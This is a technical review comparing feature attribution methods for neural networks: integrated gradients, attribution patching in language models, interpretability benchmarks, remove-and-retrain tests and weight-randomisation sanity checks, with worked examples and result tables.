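With all three values at 1, setting c₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the outside atom isn't needed. Along the straight path from zero, where all three values equal α, the output is 2α² until it reaches 1 at α = 0.71. Until then, the slope with respect to c₂ is α, and integrating it gives the outside atom a score of 0.25. The oxygen's marker also gets 0.25, and the carbon gets 0.5. Gradient times input gives all three a score of zero because the output is flat at the real input.

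Repeating the step lets credit reach atoms several bonds away. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules for the original aldehyde network, but in only 7.6% of molecules for the new one. Credit spread across the molecule in the new network, but the aldehyde atoms usually stayed near the top of the ranking, and the average area under the ROC curve was still 0.97.

Matuszek and colleagues count this spread as an error because the aldehyde group alone determines the decision. But the network does use the neighbours' markers in its calculation, and the two markers in the example are redundant, like the two smoke detectors discussed earlier. The scores mislead a user who wants to know which atoms determine the classification, but they are still a valid division of the change in output between a zero input and the actual input.

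### How far the results apply

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard. They use their networks to show that a failure can happen and why, but make no claim about whether or how often it happens in other architectures.

One hand-built network uses a more conventional kind of layer, which adds messages instead of multiplying their parts. It detects molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group, and it made no errors on about a million molecules. On this network, saliency had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, while gradient times input and integrated gradients both had 0.71. Across nearly 10,000 molecules, saliency ranked all the atoms in a molecule correctly only three times, and the other two methods never did.

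This is partly because the network encodes oxygen as a list of zeros. Gradient times input and integrated gradients therefore give the carbonyl oxygen no credit, just as they give a black pixel none. Saliency highlights the oxygen only because it also counts derivatives for elements that are absent, which Matuszek and colleagues consider accidental. All three methods also miss the atom attached to the fluorine. The network requires an atom there, but it doesn't matter which element it is.

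The trained networks in B-XAIC are a better guide to ordinary practice than either kind of hand-built network, although it is less certain how they reach their predictions. Gradient times input scored 0.83 on them, so they can't block gradients as thoroughly as r₂ does.

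## Tests against replaced activations inside language models

The tests so far were of scores for parts of an input, such as pixels, letters or atoms. Researchers who study language models often want to score parts of the model itself, usually attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. Activation patching tests such a part directly. Researchers run the model on a prompt, replace the part's activation with its activation on a different prompt, and measure how the output changes.

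A common task uses a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. The model should continue with "Mary". Running the model on the same prompt with the names swapped produces a second set of activations. If replacing one attention head's activation with the one from the swapped prompt makes the model less likely to answer "Mary", the answer depends on information that this head carries.

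Let a be the original activation, a + δ its replacement, and M the output under study, such as the log-probability of "Mary". Then

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Each part needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, plus about 459,000 MLP neurons at every position in the text. Attribution patching estimates all these effects with one gradient:

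estimated effect = Σ δᵢ · ∂M/∂aᵢ

Two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimates for every part of the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this is gradient times input under a new name. The input is an internal activation, and the baseline is its value on the other prompt instead of zero. The sign is reversed because the formula estimates the effect of removing the original value.

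Activation patching provides reference values for checking attribution scores without assuming what the model ought to use. But like in silico mutagenesis, it changes one part at a time, so replacing either of two redundant parts alone can have no effect.

### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. With two positions, the weight on the first is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first score minus the second. Suppose the patch changes s from 8 to 0. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, a change of −0.4997. But the slope of σ at s = 8 is 0.000335, so the one-gradient estimate is 0.000335 · (−8) = −0.0027, almost 200 times too small.

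The next term in the Taylor expansion is ½ · σ″(8) · (−8)² = −0.0107, four times the estimate, which is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. Adding this term still gives only −0.0134, because the curvature at 8 is also nearly zero. The sigmoid bends most sharply at about s = 1.3, and derivatives at 8 contain almost no information about that region. Splitting the patch into five equal steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at the start of each gives −0.476.

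### A reliability score and a correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply the same reasoning to whole networks. For any patched activation,

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, and δᵀHδ measures how the output curves in the direction of the patch. If H changes at a rate of at most L between the original and patched activations, the remainder is no larger than L‖δ‖³/6. One further backward pass gives the product Hδ without building H.

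Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate, which is 4 in the sigmoid example. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in the language model Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with a relative error above 50%. It flagged 40% of the heads and neurons in total, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large.

The reliability score did identify an important attribution patching error in GPT-2. Activation patching measured an effect of 0.77 for head L4H11, which detects repeated words, and ranked it 7th of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

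Zhang and Wang recommend scoring every part and correcting only the flagged ones. For the one-step correction this saves nothing, since the score already contains the second-order term and adding it to the estimate takes no more passes. Flagging saves computation only if the flagged parts then get something more expensive, such as activation patching or the multi-step correction:

estimated effect = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ / (2K²)]

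The points aₖ mark the start of each of K equal steps from a to a + δ. The error bound shrinks to L‖δ‖³/(6K²), so five steps reduce it by a factor of 25.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the patched part, not to the part's own activation function. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%.

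This comparison is weaker than it looks. If z is the input to a neuron with activation function f, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M″ · f′(z)² + M′ · f″(z)

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The local curvature f″ affects M only after multiplication by M′, whose size and sign differ from neuron to neuron. The local correction that Zhang and Wang print, ½ f″(z)δ², omits M′. Without that factor, one would expect a low correlation and large errors even if the activation function caused all the curvature.

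Their own measurements suggest that a neuron's activation function greatly affects the error of attribution patching. Patching a neuron just before this function has the same true effect as patching it just after, because the first value determines the second. But on Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. On the larger Pythia-2.8B, it was 35.4% and 6.2%. The downstream network is the same in both cases, so most of the extra error probably comes from the activation function. Taking the gradient after the function avoids this error without extra computation.

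For attention heads, the downstream explanation is more convincing. Zhang and Wang patched the heads' outputs, which come after the softmax, so a head's own nonlinearity can't cause the error.

### Accuracy and cost against integrated gradients

Attribution patching was fairly accurate for a typical head. Its median error ranged from 4.1% on Pythia-410M to 7.4% on Gemma-2-2B, and the one-step correction reduced these figures to 1.1% and 0.8%. The errors were larger for the heads with the largest true effects. The next table gives the average error on the top five of these heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the Mary and John task, and "facts" means completing factual statements.

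| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

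Integrated gradients here move one head at a time from its original activation to its replacement. Each step of the multi-step correction takes two backward passes, so five steps use as much compute as ten steps of integrated gradients. With equal compute, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction scored higher on the other two by 0.3 points or less. On Pythia-410M, the single-step correction more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for one Taylor expansion.

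Zhang and Wang also report that on this Pythia task the five-step correction was more accurate than integrated gradients with 35 steps and took less than a third of the computation. But integrated gradients had a lower error with 10 steps (17.3%) than with 35 (18.5%), and the correction has no advantage over the 10-step version.

Oddly, more steps did not help. By completeness, integrated gradients along one head's path approach that head's true effect as the number of steps grows, so the error should approach zero. An error that stays near 18% probably has a cause other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the patch the method estimates and the one the researchers measured. The errors of about 41% and 57% on factual statements may have a similar cause, and if so, they would be weak evidence about either method.

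Second derivatives also have no clear advantage in theory. Under comparable smoothness assumptions, integrated gradients has a worst-case error of L‖δ‖³/(24S²) when it takes S gradients at the midpoints of S equal steps. For ten backward passes this is L‖δ‖³/2400, compared with L‖δ‖³/150 for the five-step correction. In the sigmoid example, ten midpoint gradients give −0.4997, which is correct to four decimal places.

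The main claim for the correction is that it remains practical on large models. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model, while their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. They explain that two backward passes can give the corrections for all heads together. However, this shortcut computes a different quantity, because Hδ then includes the changes in all the other heads.

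The product M = a · b shows the difference. Suppose the patch changes both values from 1 to 0. Replacing a alone lowers M by 1. The single gradient gives exactly −1 because M is linear in a, so it needs no correction. If δ contains both changes, the second-order term for a is ½ · (−1) · (−1) = 0.5, and the "corrected" estimate is −0.5. Integrated gradients also give −0.5 when both values move together. Zhang and Wang themselves object that such joint paths mix interactions between parts into each part's score.

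### Weak and negative correlations after training

Single-gradient estimates can also fail to rank the parts of a model correctly. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five small transformers to track nested brackets, then replaced each of ten components with its average activation and measured how much the loss rose. The correlations between the estimated and measured effects in the five models were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. For the six layers of the language model Pythia-70m, the correlation was 0.05.

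With ten components per model, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it is beyond about ±0.63. Only one of the negative correlations comes close. The five models also shared their input and output weights, so they are not independent cases. The data are stronger evidence that the estimates were poor than that the true correlations are negative.

McCann's explanation is that the gradient is small and noisy near a minimum of the loss. But training brings the gradient with respect to the weights close to zero, while attribution patching uses the gradient with respect to activations. For the bracket models, which reached over 99.99% accuracy, a more direct explanation is that the output being explained was the loss, which saturates when the correct answer's probability is close to 1. If that probability is 0.9999, lowering the correct answer's logit by 10 relative to the alternatives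 raises the loss by 1.16, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.001. Using the logit difference as the output would avoid this form of saturation. Saturation is a less likely explanation for Pythia-70m, which can't predict most words in ordinary text with near certainty. There, replacing whole layers may have changed the activations too much for a linear estimate.

Integrated gradients with 32 steps had correlations above 0.9995 on the bracket models and 0.98 on Pythia-70m. McCann acknowledges that, because of completeness, this agreement checks the numerical integration and isn't independent evidence. Zhang and Wang found positive rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.72 for attribution patching of single heads in trained models, so training to convergence doesn't by itself make the method useless.

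### Normalisation, attention and completeness

Earlier repairs mostly keep a single backward pass but change how it treats certain operations. They do this partly because gradient times input with a zero baseline loses completeness in a transformer, even without bias terms. In 2022, Ali and colleagues traced this loss to normalisation and attention.

A normalisation layer divides a vector by its overall size, so doubling the vector doesn't change the result. Gradient times input scores sum to zero whenever scaling the input doesn't change the output, however large the output is. If x = (3, 4) and f is the first entry divided by the vector's length, the output is 3/5 = 0.6, but the scores are 0.384 and −0.384. Treating the length of 5 as a constant during the backward pass gives scores of 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output.

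In attention, gradient times input can produce attributions that add up to more than the output. The output is a weighted sum of the value vectors, so the attributions to the values already add up to the full output. But the weights depend on the queries and keys, which also receive attributions. For two positions with attention scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 0, the output is 0.88. The values receive a total of 0.88, the queries 0.21 and the keys 0.21, which add up to 1.30.

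Restoring completeness doesn't necessarily improve an estimate of activation patching, because the baseline in patching is usually not zero. Suppose a patch changes an activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8). The first coordinate divided by the vector's length stays at 0.6, and the ordinary gradient correctly predicts no change. Treating the length as a constant gives an estimated change of 0.6.

### Changed backward rules

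Three recent methods combine such changes. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) and RelP (Jafari and colleagues, 2025) adapt layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. GIM (Edin and colleagues, 2026) targets the softmax in attention. Arora and colleagues describe the rules as follows:

| Operation | RelP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | constant divisor | constant divisor | constant divisor |
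| Activation function φ | φ(z)/z | φ(z)/z | ordinary slope |
| Query times key | no credit | half credit to each | half credit to each |
| Softmax | constant weights | ordinary slope | slope at temperature 2 |
| Attention weight times value | all credit to the value | half credit to each | half credit to each |

The half credits address double counting in products, where gradient times input gives each factor the full amount. In attention, RelP avoids double counting by ignoring how the attention weights are computed, so a head that matters only because it affects where another head attends gets no credit.

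At temperature 2, GIM halves the attention scores before taking the slope, which makes the softmax less saturated. In the sigmoid example, this changes the estimate from −0.0027 to −0.071, still a seventh of the true change. GIM also addresses redundancy in attention. When two positions hold the same information, lowering the weight on one shifts weight to the other, and the output hardly changes.

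Crediting such positions moves the scores away from those of single-part patching, which correctly gives each position a small effect. This may be why GIM did worse than attribution patching on the five most important heads in 12 of 13 comparisons by Zhang and Wang. But in a smaller test over all heads of Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, so its effect depends on which heads the test includes.

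AtP* (Kramár and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to activation patching. For a patched query or key, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. It also repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time, so that a positive direct effect and a negative effect through a later layer do not cancel. Zhang and Wang had no official code, so they wrote their own version, which cut the error on the Pythia heads from 4.4% to 2.9%. They describe the gradient-blocking step differently from Kramár and colleagues and count only one backward pass, so their result may not represent the original method.

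### Integrated gradients for connections

EAP-IG (Hanna and colleagues, 2024) scores the connections between a model's parts. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in the sending part's output between two prompts by the gradient at the receiving part's input. EAP-IG averages this gradient over several mixtures of the two prompts. Each mixture takes one forward and one backward pass for all the connections, so the method is practical for large models, but its scores reflect all the connections changing together.

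The usual formula only approximates integrated gradients for an internal activation. It multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient, although the activation may change unevenly as the prompt changes. If h = x² and M = h², moving x from 0 to 1 raises M by 1. The gradient with respect to h is 2h = 2x², which averages 2/3 along the path, so the formula gives 2/3. The exact method, called conductance, multiplies each small change in h by the gradient at that point and adds up the products, which gives 1. Arora and colleagues found that the difference rarely matters in practice. With five steps, the two versions scored 0.82 and 0.83 on the benchmark described next.

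### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025. It tests four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as predicting names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, for 12 combinations of model and task. Each attribution method ranks the model's parts. The test then keeps the activations of the top-ranked parts, from 0.1% to 100% of the total, and replaces each remaining part's activation with the one it has on a contrasting prompt.

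The main score is the area under a curve showing how much of the original difference between two answers' logits remains. The curve is at 0 when every part's activation is replaced and at 1 for the intact model. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because removing parts that work against the answer can make the difference larger than in the intact model.

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues re-evaluated the main methods on attention heads and whole MLP blocks. They added a measure called compactness, which is based on how often the model still prefers the original answer and gives more weight to small selections. The averages on the validation set were:

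| Method | Area | Compactness | Backward passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100 to 1,000 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | 100 to 1,000 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 | 100 to 1,000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 | 500 to 5,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 | 3,000 to 30,000 |
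| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 | 100 to 1,000 |

Gradient times input did no better than a random ranking on several combinations. Integrated gradients with ten steps nearly tripled its average result, and using thirty steps gave no further improvement. Expected gradients did as well as integrated gradients with only one gradient per pair of prompts, taken at a random point between the two. Because the scores are averages over many pairs, the random points together cover the path. In this setting, averaging over a path therefore takes no more computation than taking every gradient at the original prompt.

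AttnLRP and GIM matched integrated gradients on the main score using a single modified backward pass. AttnLRP keeps the ordinary softmax gradient, so GIM's softmax change is probably not what produces the high scores. Completeness doesn't explain them either. When Arora and colleagues let the gradient flow through queries and keys in RelP, credit was no longer conserved, but the average score rose from 0.72 to 0.85. Another version, with a softmax rule that conserves credit, scored only 0.56.

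The low score for gradient times input depends partly on the implementation. An entry labelled AtP averages 0.87 on the ten combinations where it has a result, while gradient times input averages 0.49 on the same ten. Arora and colleagues treat the two methods as the same formula, so the difference must come from an implementation detail, perhaps whether each entry averages signed scores or their absolute values. On the test set, the benchmark's previously published entries come to about 0.56 for attribution patching and 0.85 for its integrated version.

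Agreement with activation patching was not enough for a high score. Exact patching, which replaced one part's activations at a time with those from the other prompt, averaged 1.15 and took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task. The reverse, putting one part's original activations into a run on the other prompt, averaged 0.28, hardly better than random. The benchmark replaces many parts together, so the effect of replacing one part alone only roughly indicates its rank. Arora and colleagues' own method, which learns a ranking by gradient descent on a loss close to the benchmark's score, reached 2.06, well above every method that uses a fixed formula.

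Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark on connections, with exact corrections for one connection at a time. The multi-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings. For GPT-2 on the name task, the areas were 1.19 for EAP, 1.83 for EAP-IG and 2.24 for the correction. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the same task, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 and the correction 2.15.

### From whole blocks to single neurons

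The disadvantage of gradient times input largely disappeared when Arora and colleagues scored smaller parts. They used Llama-3.1-8B on eight tasks in grammar and arithmetic, with separate scores for each position in the text:

| Parts and tasks | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, grammar | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, arithmetic | 0.14 | 1.09 |
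| MLP neurons, grammar | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| MLP neurons, arithmetic | 1.21 | 1.13 |

Averaged over the eight tasks, gradient times input scored 1.49 on neurons and integrated gradients 1.47. Each method was limited to 5,000 backward passes, so gradient times input, which needs only one gradient per pair of prompts, could use up to ten times as many pairs. AttnLRP did slightly better than both, at 1.63.

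The size of the change probably explains much of this. The leading error of a one-gradient estimate grows with the square of the patch's size, so dividing a patch into 100 equal pieces reduces the error for each piece by a factor of about 10,000 and the total error by a factor of about 100. Replacing a whole MLP block is a large change, while replacing one neuron is usually a small one. This also fits another finding by Arora and colleagues, that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with their learned ranking mainly about MLP blocks and much less about attention heads.

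## Tests that remove features, retrain the model or change its weights

Deletion tests apply the language-model benchmark's method, ranking a model's parts and replacing many of them together, to an input. Researchers rank the pixels or words by attribution score, blank out the highest-ranked ones and record how far the output falls. They treat a steeper fall as a sign of a better attribution. These tests work on any network and any data because they don't require knowing the correct attribution in advance. Most of the earlier comparisons of path methods on photographs relied on them.

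A photograph with half its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the output, whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

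### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues included retraining in their test, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, the new network should have low accuracy. They ran the test on three datasets and trained five networks for each setting.

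They compared the attribution methods with a random ranking and a simple edge filter, neither of which uses the network. The table gives the new networks' percentage accuracy on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food 101) with the top-ranked 90% of pixels removed. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
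| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The single gradient did better than integrated gradients, but both did worse than chance. Hooker and colleagues did not test gradient times input.

Hooker and colleagues also trained networks on only the top 10% of pixels, and the results suggest why the methods did worse than chance. On Birdsnap, the top 10% by integrated gradients gave an accuracy of 62.64%, and the bottom 10%, which remains after removing the top 90%, gave 60.30%. A random 10% gave about 38%. Both ends of the ranking were thus far more informative than a random sample, as one would expect from a ranking by signed score. Such a ranking puts the strongest evidence for the class at the top and the strongest evidence against it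 at the bottom. When they squared the scores before ranking, the gradient and integrated gradients did slightly better than chance.

The pattern of blanks may also help the new network in a way that random blanks can't. If an attribution method tends to pick out the edges of a bird, the blanks trace its outline, and the network can learn to recognise the outline.

The last three methods in the table all use 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. For each pixel,

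average of g² = variance of g + (average of g)²

Suppose a pixel's gradient is 3, −3, 2 and −2 on four noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad gives the pixel a score of 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 6.5. Hooker and colleagues found that the square of the average gradient was usually small, so the last two methods nearly agree. They also noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. They left the reason for future work.

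Two later studies ran ROAR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and integrated gradients again did poorly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until researchers removed the 70% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that integrated gradients did badly even though it satisfies completeness and sensitivity.

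### What retraining measures

Retraining fixes one problem but creates another, because accuracy is then measured on a different network from the one the attribution explained. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues accept that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

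Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried a signal. They fitted a linear model, then removed features in what they call the worst possible order, with the four informative ones last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until only the informative features were left. They took this result as evidence that ROAR works.

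But all 16 features also contained a shared source of noise, much stronger than the signal. The best linear model uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it, so they are suppressors, like the second sensor described earlier. Removing them without retraining ruins the model's predictions, but a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining features. The "worst" ranking therefore partly reflects what the original model relies on, even though it is wrong about the data.

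Song, Cha and Seo prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop) that a ranking can do better on ROAR after losing all its information about the model. In their example, an input consists of two coin flips and the label equals the first. Half of the attribution maps pick out the first coin and half the second, depending on the model. If every map is replaced with one that picks the first coin, the new maps contain no information about which model produced them, but their ROAR result is better because ROAR now always removes the informative feature.

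Their experiments show how much the shape of the removed area matters. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, they compared two removal methods that don't use the network, one removing randomly scattered pixels and the other a single randomly placed rectangle.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
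| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object such as a bird. "Worse than random" is therefore a weaker criticism than it sounds, and SmoothGrad-Squared may succeed in large part because it removes whole objects.

Song and colleagues then blurred the finished attribution maps. Blurring lowered accuracy after retraining in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. The same happened in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant of ROAR that Rong and colleagues designed in 2022 to reduce such confounding effects. The maps included squared versions of gradient times input and integrated gradients. These counts show only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small.

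Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, as Song and colleagues stress, but it can make the existing information easier to use. This happened in some of Rao and colleagues' tests on grids of photographs. The improvement from blurring therefore doesn't by itself prove that ROAR is mistaken. The rectangles are better evidence because they contained no information about the model.

Redundant features are a problem for removal tests with or without retraining. If either of two features is enough to determine the label, removing one doesn't reduce a retrained network's accuracy, because the network learns to use the other. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing different fractions of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant ones are gone.

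### Comparing the top with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, turned the comparison between the two ends of the ranking into a test called DiffROAR:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy after training on the top k% of pixels − accuracy after training on the bottom k%

They rank pixels by the size of the gradient, so pixels with strong negative evidence no longer rank last. A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means the pixels with small gradients are more informative than those with large ones.

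For ordinary networks, DiffROAR depended on the task. It was positive for a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers and close to 0 for a similar network on pictures of clothes. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when k was below about 40%.

Shah and colleagues also tested networks after adversarial training. In this method, an algorithm alters each training image within a small limit to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image. For these networks, DiffROAR was positive on all four datasets, and larger limits raised it further. With k at 20%, three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 1 and 2 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

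The tested method most similar to gradient times input was a ranking by the gradient multiplied by the sign of the pixel value. For an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this did better than ranking by the size of the gradient, though an adversarially trained network still did better.

DiffROAR also relies on retraining, so Shah and colleagues checked the result on images where they knew which part mattered. Each BlockMNIST image has a top and a bottom block. Either block can contain the handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

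When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top block, the gradients of ordinary networks did not highlight the square either. They concluded that gradients "leak", meaning that the gradients for one image highlight places where the digit appears in other images as well as where it appears in that one.

A simplified version shows what this means for gradient times input. An input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and all the others are 0. Shah and colleagues proved that an extremely wide network with one hidden layer can reach an optimal solution in which the gradient has the same size c at each of the first five positions and is 0 at the other five. If the third number is 1, the gradient and the products are

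gradient = (c, c, c, c, c, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

gradient × input = (0, 0, c, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Gradient times input identifies exactly which position mattered for this input, which saliency can't do. The gradient is still correct, because putting a 1 at any of the first five positions would change the output.

In BlockMNIST, multiplying by the input helps less because the square also has bright pixels. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP all highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks. Occlusion, which blanks out a small patch and records the change in the output, did too. Occlusion uses no gradients, so its scores suggest that the square did affect the output, though not enough to change the predicted class. Some of the leakage therefore seems to describe the network correctly.

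### Protein models and noisy training

In *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful* (2023), Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues asked whether a form of training that needs less computation could also make gradient attributions faithful. They generated protein sequences of 40 amino acids. A sequence was in the positive class if it contained a run of at least six amino acids from a given set, such as those common in helices. Every sequence also contained a distractor, a short stretch with some amino acids from the same set mixed with others. The networks classified the test sequences perfectly, with or without the distractor.

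The researchers then measured the share of an attribution's top-ranked positions that lay inside the run. The table gives the range over three such tasks for a convolutional network.

| Training | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.41–0.45 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Dropout | 0.32–0.39 | 0.33–0.86 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Weight decay | 0.45–0.52 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.86–0.88 |
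| Random noise added to inputs | 0.79–0.82 | 0.77–0.99 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The text of the paper gives even lower figures for the first two methods without regularisation, 0.12 and 0.09, which don't match the table.

Integrated gradients worked well however the network was trained. The plain gradient failed on ordinary networks but outperformed integrated gradients after adversarial training. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary data, so Adebayo and colleagues looked for an alternative. Adding random noise to the training inputs nearly closed the gap without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

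They suggest that integrated gradients benefit from the baseline, but it is equally possible that most of the improvement came from multiplying by the input. The plain gradient includes derivatives for every amino acid absent from a position, and these can be large in the distractor, where a few substitutions would complete a run. Gradient times input would remove these derivatives while computing only one gradient, but the study did not include it.

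Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on about 36,000 variants of an antibody to predict whether they bind to another protein. The aligned sequences contain gap symbols that carry no information about binding. The ordinary network's gradients gave these symbols considerable weight, unlike those of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. This is weaker evidence than the results on the artificial tasks, because the researchers suspect that the ordinary network uses the gaps to keep track of positions.

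Like removing the bias terms, regularised training produces a different network, so it can't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

### Do the signs match the effect of removal?

Most deletion tests use only the order of the scores. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) checks their signs. Its test removes the word or image region with the largest absolute score. The model's confidence in its answer should then fall if that score was positive and rise if it was negative. The paper averages results over three ways of removing a feature and nine datasets in language and visual question answering.

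The table lists transformers separately from simpler networks that have a single attention mechanism. It also reports an ordinary deletion test, which measures the average drop in confidence after removing the top 5 to 50% of features.

| Method | Wrong signs, simpler networks | Wrong signs, transformers | Drop, simpler networks | Drop, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
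| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Attention weight times its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% | 0.36 | 0.13 |

On the simpler networks, a single gradient was nearly as good as integrated gradients. On the transformers, the single gradient's signs were no better than chance, and those of integrated gradients were only slightly better.

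Liu and colleagues found that wrong signs became more common as they added layers. Normalisation may also cause wrong signs, because it can make the products for a word's entries nearly cancel, as in the earlier example with (3, 4). The total is then small, and its sign is nearly meaningless.

One weakness of the test itself is that it counts all wrong signs equally. If a sentence contains two words with the same meaning, removing one may raise or lower the confidence by only 0.001, but a wrong sign there counts as much as one where the confidence changes by 0.5.

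### Random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, proposed testing attributions by changing the model instead of the input. One version of the test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. Another randomises a single layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. An attribution that explains what the network has learned should change when the weights are randomised. Wang and colleagues describe a companion test that trains a network on shuffled labels. They also list measures of similarity between attributions, including rank correlation and a structural index designed for images.

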